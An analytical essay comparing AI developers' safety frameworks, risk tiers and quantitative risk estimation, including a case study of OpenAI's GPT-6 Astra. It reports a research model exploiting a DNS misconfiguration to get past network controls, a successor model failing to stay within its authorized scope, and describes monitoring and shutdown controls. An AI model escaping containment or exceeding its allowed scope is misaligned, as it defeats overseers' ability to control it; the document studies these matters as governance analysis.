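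OpenAI presented the 2025 update as setting stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the standard for High "doesn't really say anything", since sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard at any dangerous level of capability. The criticism is fair, although the minimum results for individual safeguards do add something, because an engineer can check whether a classifier blocks the required share of test requests. But OpenAI chooses those minimums for each deployment, and the framework doesn't explain how good results on five safeguards would show that the risk is sufficiently small.

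The missing number can change the deployment decision. If a model would add a yearly risk *r* without safeguards, and a company will accept at most *c*, the safeguards must prevent at least a fraction 1 − *c*/*r* of the harm. For example, a model without safeguards might add 4 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands. A committee member who accepts an added risk of 1 in 1,000 would need safeguards that stop 75% of those attacks, while one who accepts 1 in 10,000 would need 97.5%. If tests show that the safeguards stop 95%, the first member would vote to deploy the model and the second would vote against it, although they agree about the model, the tier and the test results.

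### Meta's named level for what remains

Meta avoids part of this problem by using the same scale before and after mitigation, so its framework describes the result safeguards must achieve. They must reduce a High model's risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model, which Meta defines as one that could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario.

Taken literally, the description is a standard no real filter could meet. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with an attack, the model could still contribute substantially on the hundredth. Meta's assessors must therefore have some tolerable failure rate in mind, but the framework doesn't give one.

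Meta's table of thresholds allows further development of a Critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the explanation below the table allows it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. An assessor who relied on the table could therefore approve a training run that would have to stop under the explanation.

Meta also qualifies its security requirement more for Critical models than for High ones. At both levels it restricts access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering, but at Critical it promises this only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta may have added this only because a thief would try harder to steal a more dangerous model, but it still lets Meta do less for commercial reasons at the level where theft would matter most.

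### Anthropic's weighing of benefits

For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after mitigation. It then rates the overall risk and explains whether and why the benefits justify it. Anthropic can withhold a model rated "low" or release one rated "high".

A reader can therefore accept every risk rating in a report and still reject the decision. Suppose two reviewers agree that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. One expects the model to speed up medical research by years, and the other expects rival models to provide nearly the same benefit if it isn't deployed. They will disagree about whether the risk is justified, and the policy doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk.

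This approach has the advantage of being open about a trade-off that other rules leave out. OpenAI's committee is not required to consider the model's benefits, although safeguards can make the model much less useful to legitimate users. A rule that ignores benefits is easier to apply, but it gives a committee no stated reason to prefer a safeguard that blocks few legitimate requests over one that blocks many.

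The timing of the reports weakens the link between a rating and a particular release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It must also discuss whether decisions to use certain models internally between reports still appear reasonable. An overall rating such as August's "low" therefore covers several models and may come after the decisions it helps to justify.

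### The European code

The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can express the estimate in words, in a matrix or in numbers. The code's own examples include a single word such as "moderate". Signatories must also explain how they use their tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests and safeguards.

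Signatories may proceed only if they find both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict it, or keep it off the market. This rule is firmer than Anthropic's because a finding of unacceptable risk is binding. But each signatory writes its own acceptance criterion, so one company could accept a yearly chance of catastrophe a thousand times as large as another's, and both could comply if they justified their choices.

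OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for the code, and explains there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the computing power thresholds that bring a model under the law. The same model can therefore be subject to two sets of tiers within one company. Google DeepMind (2025) has added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its process, and in April 2026 it introduced another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

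### When rivals' conduct changes the requirement

OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must confirm and announce the change, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

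The condition about overall risk matters most of these, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and a rival's stop 60%. If an attacker tries both models and the outcomes are independent, the chance of succeeding with at least one is 43% (1 − 0.95 × 0.60). If OpenAI weakened its safeguards to stop only 65% of attackers, that chance would rise to 61% (1 − 0.65 × 0.60). OpenAI would still be more protective than the rival, so only the condition about overall risk could prevent the change, and only if the committee considered 18 percentage points a meaningful increase.

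The main argument for such clauses is that safeguards on one model achieve little when attackers can use another. Strict filters also block scientists and security staff, so a company may be hindering their work for almost no gain in safety. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop, careless ones will determine the pace of development.

The argument against commitments tied to competitors' safeguards is that they let standards fall in steps. Suppose five companies each promise to be slightly safer than the least careful company. If that company weakens its safeguards, the other four can do the same without breaking their promises. Each company also has a commercial interest in judging its rivals careless, and usually has to judge them without inside information. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own commitments about competitors apply.

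Those commitments have the opposite effect to OpenAI's clause, since they describe when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. The first two in the table below apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
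| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, since a single careless competitor makes the second row inapplicable. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that situation but doesn't commit to one. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the commitments about highly capable models may no longer be hypothetical. It would be hard to show clear evidence that no competitor is close when OpenAI has a model of Astra's ability.

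Anthropic makes it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to a rival's conduct. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in the case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. When industry-wide risk is high, the company must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment and what it did to alert the public.

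Meta limits the effect of rivals in another way. In its cyber scenarios, it compares the cost and time of an attack with a baseline of what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so a rival's release can't make Meta's own model look harmless.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had never designated a model Critical before Astra, so the case shows what its strictest rule does in practice.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding about Astra | What OpenAI did or disclosed |
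|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical cyber capability | Paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stronger security requirements |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Meets the Critical threshold | Called for stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| 3 September | Critical | Released Astra with restricted cyber functions |

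OpenAI based its August finding on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert opinion. It responded with isolated test environments, encrypted weights, and limits on the networks and tools that Astra could use. It also monitored all agentic use, in which the model carried out tasks with some independence, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations.

The tier's contribution to the pauses is harder to determine because OpenAI was also dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. According to OpenAI's August account, the break-in led it to stop its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success at tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI attributed that pause to both developments.

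Other measures do follow directly from the possible Critical rating. OpenAI applied its strictest security controls to Astra because it had found that the model might be Critical. It already monitored training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as telling reporters that work would stay paused for as long as it took to meet the requirements.

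After more tests, OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists isolation, monitoring and encryption of saved versions of the model among the stronger restrictions.

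OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organizations, with subscribers and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses. OpenAI also said that, in retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This offers some reassurance about the release, but the break-in came from a model under internal testing, where those safeguards did not apply.

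### Whether OpenAI followed its rule

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, and OpenAI's announcement of 1 September still linked to the 2025 update.

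OpenAI can reasonably argue that it acted earlier than its rule required. It had not designated Astra as Critical in August, so the duty to halt did not yet apply, but it still stopped whatever work failed its new security requirements. Its September announcement has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, which could count as the missing standard.

A stricter reader would object that some training and testing of Astra continued in mid-August, when the company already thought the model might be Critical. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so the August finding should have mattered under that rule. If OpenAI specified the standard only when it announced the designation, it also wrote the standard with a particular finished model in mind, and outsiders could not have checked beforehand whether Astra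 would pass.

The two readings differ over what "reached", "halt" and "specified" mean, not over what Astra can do. The evidence suggests that the possible rating in August changed OpenAI's conduct more than the definite rating in September, which came two days before release.

The Dukakis Institute, a policy organization, credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, even against OpenAI's own interest. It objects that OpenAI set both the scale and the Critical threshold, and also did the assessment. A company that designates its own model Critical is at least not using the label to make the model look safe, but the same arrangement would let another company rate a similar model only High.

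### Stops that no tier required

OpenAI stopped work again within three weeks of the release, this time because of an observed containment failure rather than a new capability rating. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to get past network controls and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

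Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal safety tests. A Critical rating alone can't explain this decision, because OpenAI had just released a model rated Critical.

The tier probably still mattered indirectly. For a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. In that report, staff can claim, among other things, that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones. They could not have claimed this for GPT-6.1 Astra after those tests, and would have had to rely on monitoring or on limits to what the model could do. The tier therefore determines whether OpenAI has to argue that a model is safe, but the argument's success depends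 on the evidence about alignment. The public scale has no term for whether the argument succeeds, so GPT-6 Astra and its successor could have the same rating but opposite deployment decisions.

OpenAI has since put more weight on those arguments. In late September it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour. OpenAI's November statement on managing risk covers research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects safety cases to slow its releases, and that a new control system can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by then, so the 2025 definitions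 of High and Critical presumably still apply.

### One capability under four rules

Applying the rules to one hypothetical model shows how far they agree. In tests, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need six weeks to find, at a tenth of the team's cost. It gets stuck about once a day and needs an operator's help.

| Rule | Likely rating | What follows |
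|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High; Critical on a looser reading | Safeguards before release, or a halt in development |
| Meta | High | Release only after reduction to "moderate or lower" |
| Anthropic | No threshold for cyberattacks | A judgment about overall risk and benefit |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on the company's own tiers | Release only if the company finds the risk acceptable |

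The daily help disqualifies the model from the first route to Critical under OpenAI's full definition, but not under the looser paraphrase OpenAI used for Astra. Which of OpenAI's two wordings applies therefore determines whether the rule requires safeguards before release or a halt in development.

The model fits Meta's scenario for software flaws almost exactly. Assessors would still have to decide whether the result could be large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and for software that millions of people use, they would probably say yes.

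None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers people who use a model to hack. The company can add other threats to a Risk Report, and it has a usage policy and other safeguards outside this framework. Hacking ability would also count in its assessment of misalignment. But the table of thresholds wouldn't require Anthropic to treat this model differently from one that couldn't hack.

All three companies would probably release such a model with filters and restricted access. Their promises differ more than their likely actions, but those promises would lead them to act differently if a filter turned out to be expensive or a rival was about to release first.

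### When the threshold moves

A developer can also change a result by rewriting the threshold, without changing the model. Anthropic reworded two of its four thresholds between February and July 2026.

| Threshold | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons | Significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | Replaces scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
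| Damage from those weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
| Automated research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Progress at double the rate, probably still accelerating, or full replacement of research staff |

The weapons threshold became easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. A model that shows a team how to make an agent about as deadly as COVID-19, without the specialist the team would otherwise need, meets the July threshold but not February's, which required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model that halves the time an existing group of specialists would need to make something much worse probably meets February's threshold but not July's, because it doesn't replace any of them. Anthropic made the change in May and said it was meant to follow the threat of concern more closely.

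The pace required to cross the automated research threshold went up between the February and July wordings. Suppose AI progress averaged 1 unit a year from 2018 to 2024, and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI was 1.5. Suppose also that a company now makes steady progress of 2.2 units a year, and would make 0.9 without its models. It has crossed the February threshold, because its models let it do more than two average years of work in one. It hasn't crossed the July threshold, because its progress isn't accelerating and, though more than double the 0.9 it would make without its models, is less than double the earlier peak of 1.5.

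The July wording also allowed the same finding if a doubling was expected or if models could replace the research staff.

Anthropic defends such changes by saying that it learns what its words failed to capture. It wanted to detect when AI starts improving AI faster and faster, and discussion revealed that a fast but steady pace could also meet the old wording. Keeping a threshold that measures the wrong thing would make the policy more stable but less useful. Anthropic also records every change with a reason. The strongest evidence on its side is that it later declared the reworded threshold met, which it is unlikely to have done if it had rewritten the threshold to avoid the consequences.

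Changes to a threshold raise suspicion because developers make them to their own frameworks, around the time the threshold starts to matter. A threshold only needs close interpretation once models approach it, which is also when complying with it becomes expensive. The weapons change came in late May, shortly before Anthropic published its safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A year earlier, in the same month that it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Its stated reason was that dangerous help with weapons was more likely to spread through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than through stolen weights.

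In 2024 the company had also concluded that a model's ability to survive and copy itself did not call for ASL-3, so it turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Each explanation is plausible, but several of the revisions relaxed a requirement, and readers have only the company's word that it would have made them anyway.

Whenever developers change a threshold, they could rate their current models under both the old and the new wording. This would help outsiders tell whether the change reflects new knowledge or a retreat from a commitment. If both wordings give the same result, the change does not affect how those models are handled. If only the old wording would have required action, the company has to defend that difference for a real model.

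### Who decides, and who may overrule

Even with fixed wording, the result can depend on who applies it.

| Developer | Who rates the model | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, which can reject the group's advice | A committee of the board |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | The same two, with the Chief AI Officer's approval | The board |
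| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, whose approval is needed only in some cases |

At OpenAI, one group assesses safeguards and leadership decides whether to deploy. The company records the group's recommendation and employees can ask for a summary, so disagreement is visible internally. Leadership can still reject advice to wait. At Meta, the two officials who assign the risk threshold also judge whether mitigations are adequate. One of them, the director, reports to the other, so neither has to persuade a peer.

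Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and approves decisions under it, which is an unusual combination of duties. The board must approve any change to the text, but the officer can reinterpret "significantly help" without a board vote. As a check, Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously. About once a year, it also commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were right.

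In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's work includes the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The announcement came as California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents of "loss of control".

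thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

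These assessors will test claims about, for example, whether training rewarded a model for subverting its safeguards. Their first assignments concern alignment and safeguards, so OpenAI still decides whether a model is High or Critical.

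## Putting numbers behind the tiers

Outside assessors could check a rating such as High or "low" more easily if the developer also published its estimate of the probability of harm and the highest probability it will accept. Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have developed procedures for producing these numbers. Others have asked experts for the estimates the procedures require, and the experts' answers sometimes differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

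### A tolerance and two indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the organization SaferAI, covers every step from setting an acceptable level of risk to determining the safeguards a model needs. The first step is to set a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as probability times severity over a period, for example a chance of less than 1% a year of $500 million in damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer describes a harmful scenario in words and sets a maximum yearly probability for it.

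The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually by the model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work, for example by how many conversations a month get past them. Once a model reaches the threshold on a risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a matching threshold on the control indicator. If they can't, development stops until they can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies the same concepts when it grades developers.

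A risk model connects these measurements to the tolerance by breaking a harm into steps that someone can estimate. In an invented example, a developer will accept at most 0.01 expected attacks a year (roughly a 1% chance of one), counting only attacks that succeed because of its model and cause over $500 million in damage. It expects 20 criminal groups to each attempt one attack a year with the model's help.

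| Model's score on a hacking test | What it adds to each group's chance of success | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 percentage points | 0.04 | 75% |
| 60% | 1 percentage point | 0.2 | 95% |
| 80% | 5 percentage points | 1 | 99% |

If a model scores 60%, safeguards must stop 1 − 0.01/0.2, or 95%, of attacks. The developer can also start from its safeguards: if the best ones stop 95% of attacks, it must not let a model score above 60%. Campos and colleagues expect developers to usually work in this second direction, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

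A developer that releases the 80% model with safeguards that stop 95% of attacks has accepted 0.05 attacks a year, five times the tolerance in the example, even if it never published a tolerance. When Campos and colleagues wrote their paper, every developer was setting its tolerance only implicitly, through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders couldn't work out what it was.

The calculation depends on the second column. If a score of 60% added 5 percentage points instead of 1, safeguards that stop 95% of attacks would leave five times the tolerated risk, even though both indicators met their thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a similar example, which it marks as fictional, and acknowledges in a footnote that such links between capabilities and risks remain difficult to establish.

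Campos and colleagues think regulators should, in principle, set the risk tolerance. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures of an aircraft to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Under the EU's code for AI, each company sets its own figure, and the companies' risks add up. If ten developers each accepted a 1% yearly chance of the same kind of disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

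### Bands, and the choice between numbers and scenarios

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core by following sequences of failures and combining their probabilities, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They can draw on failure rates for pumps and valves, but a neural network has no such parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore has assessors place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving single figures.

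An assessor starts from a list of the system's aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the areas of society it can affect. The assessor traces paths forward from these aspects to possible harms, and backward from harms to whatever in the system could make them possible. For each path, the assessor chooses bands using test results and experience with comparable systems, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method also covers harms from a system's incompetence, which capability thresholds miss.

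Bands show uncertainty, but the combined range widens quickly when a harm has several steps. Suppose an assessor puts two steps at 1 to 10% and a third at 10 to 100%. The chance that all three happen is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a thousandfold range from three tenfold bands. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel. With each true value equally likely to lie anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results would span a factor of about 46. But the errors probably aren't independent because, as Jackson and colleagues note, a model good at creating malware is also likely to be good at evading detection.

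Some risks may not suit numbers. Experts from government, industry and universities discussed which ones do at a meeting convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), the memo from that meeting, recommends numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, scenarios where it isn't, and capability tiers only where scenarios also fail. Most developers, by contrast, start with capability tiers.

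Cyberattacks are their best candidate for numerical tiers. Past attacks provide a baseline, existing reporting systems will record many new ones, and minor AI-aided attacks will probably come before major ones. A tier could therefore be defined as an X% chance of Y harm. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary too much for a useful estimate of severity, and damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. For such risks, the top tier would mean that a chosen scenario has fully occurred, and lower tiers would mean that it has partly occurred. That could work for harms that build up slowly, but the first partial signs of an irreversible loss of control might come too late to prevent it.

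Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers as large as the possible measurement error, so that a borderline model doesn't end up in too low a tier. Suppose a tier starts at a yearly risk of 1% and estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. A model with an estimated risk of 0.4% belongs in the tier, because its true risk could be 1.2%. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of 100, every model above an estimated 0.01% belongs there, and the tier does little to separate models.

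### Two groups of experts on hacking

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a relationship like the one in the second column of the invented table. They asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware in a large American company's systems after tricking its way in. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put the chance without AI at 25%.

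The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest one their AI model could solve. The experts worked in two separate groups with the same material. They wrote down each estimate, discussed it for five minutes and revised it. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the questions.

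| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A, final estimates | Group B, final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups nearly agreed about a weak model but disagreed sharply about a strong one. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that the exercises are isolated puzzles while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. If a tier began at a 50% chance of success, group A would include a model that solves the four-hour task, while group B would exclude even a model that solves the hardest one. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because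 the experts disagree about what the tests measure.

Discussion seems to have brought people's estimates closer to those of their own group. On the four-hour task, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55%, towards colleagues who settled on 60%. On the hardest task, a member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard the task was to how realistic it was. A company that consulted only one of the groups would have seen near-agreement and had no reason to expect such different answers from another panel. However, only five people estimated the hardest tasks, and some participants felt drawn towards higher numbers because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

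*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a larger project from December 2025, covers whole attacks, including how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, their success at each step and the damage. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its range of estimates and calculates the total, which gives a range of expected yearly damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, the project found that AI increased the risk for every type of attack it modelled, though for different reasons.

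Because suitable experts are scarce, some researchers have used language models instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes ways to check the models' estimates, such as testing whether they change in the right direction when the imagined attacker becomes more skilled. An estimator can pass this check and still underestimate every risk by a factor of ten. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used 50 copies of a small OpenAI model and gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds. Agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence of how much human experts would disagree. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

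### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

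The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, these medians mean that the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, the kind of figure a control indicator needs.

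Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A later survey by the same institute nevertheless found a median risk of 0.3% again, for a slightly broader event that also included $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different samples, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, it is a reason for caution about forecasts of the form "if a model passes this test, the risk will be five times as high", which risk indicators rely on.

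The forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that is the difference between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

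Verbal terms would have hidden most of this disagreement, because the lowest term on the American intelligence scale, "almost no chance", starts at 1%, and about three-quarters of the forecasters gave estimates at or below that. How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Everyone in the middle half of the forecasters would put the epidemic's likelihood above the 1 in 100,000 that Britain's national risk assessment generally requires, but they would disagree about whether it was below a tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

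Parry and colleagues could also check some of the forecasts against a randomized trial. In the eight-week trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The forecasters predicted how many would complete all three core tasks.

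| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups of novices, so the trial gave no clear evidence that AI helped. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions.

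Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result and each other's forecasts. Their median forecast for the epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers were much closer together. Some of that convergence may have come from a wish to agree with the others, as in the hacking study, rather than from the new evidence.

### Whether the numbers deserve trust

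The main objection to such estimates is that nobody can check them against the catastrophes they describe, because none has happened. Jackson and colleagues, who summarize a workshop of 22 experts, call this a fundamental problem. They suggest checking parts of a risk model instead, for example by comparing its estimate for one step with the results of a trial like Active Site's.

Forecasts of the trial could be scored within months, but forecasts of the epidemic can't be usefully scored. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the forecaster who gave 0.005% will have done better than the one who gave 1%, but the likelihood ratio favouring the first will be only 0.99995/0.99, or about 1.01 to 1.

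The 15 people who did best on the questions that could be scored still disagreed widely about the risk of an epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers spanned a factor of more than 70. Even so, the virologists can learn from their 40% estimate, which turned out to be badly wrong. If they had instead written that AI "could provide meaningful help", no trial result would have clearly contradicted them.

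Workshop participants also warned that a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy. Small changes in poorly known inputs may change its results greatly, and adding detail adds more of these inputs. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that may be correlated from 10 to 45. Some researchers represent these dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes then needs up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities, far more than a panel of experts could estimate carefully.

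Jackson and colleagues propose using several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten, yet the same safeguard might reduce the damage most in both. That is enough to choose a safeguard, but a developer needs the absolute level of risk to know whether an AI model is within its risk tolerance. Most risk models cover only some of the ways a harm could happen, so participants saw the totals as closer to lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but cannot confirm that it is within tolerance, which is what developers most need to establish.

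A number can also give an expert's guess more authority than it deserves. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) treats even a consensus of experts as weak evidence, since they may share the same bias. The best reply is that a published spread of estimates shows how weak the evidence is. It also shows that the experts disagree about the danger, not just about what the words mean. That was unclear in the dispute over Anthropic's "low" rating. In the hacking study, the gap between 38% and 70% led the researchers to a specific dispute about how realistic the exercises were, which someone could now investigate.

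Developers have their own reasons to avoid numbers. Workshop participants worried that a company could face legal and reputational consequences if it disclosed a risk before it had a safeguard in place, and they suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosures. A company that publishes a 0.3% chance of mass deaths is presumably more exposed to lawsuits and bad press than one that calls the risk "low".

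### A tier with a range beside it

A developer can keep its tiers for making decisions and publish a range and a level of confidence beside each one. Anthropic's estimates for new biological weapons, which give a range for each step, already come close to this. A full rating might read as follows, with invented figures:

"Residual risk is moderate. With current safeguards, this model adds between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The median estimate is 3 in 1,000. The range covers the middle half of answers from 30 experts in two separate panels. Our confidence is low because nobody has tested the safeguards against a skilled attacker."

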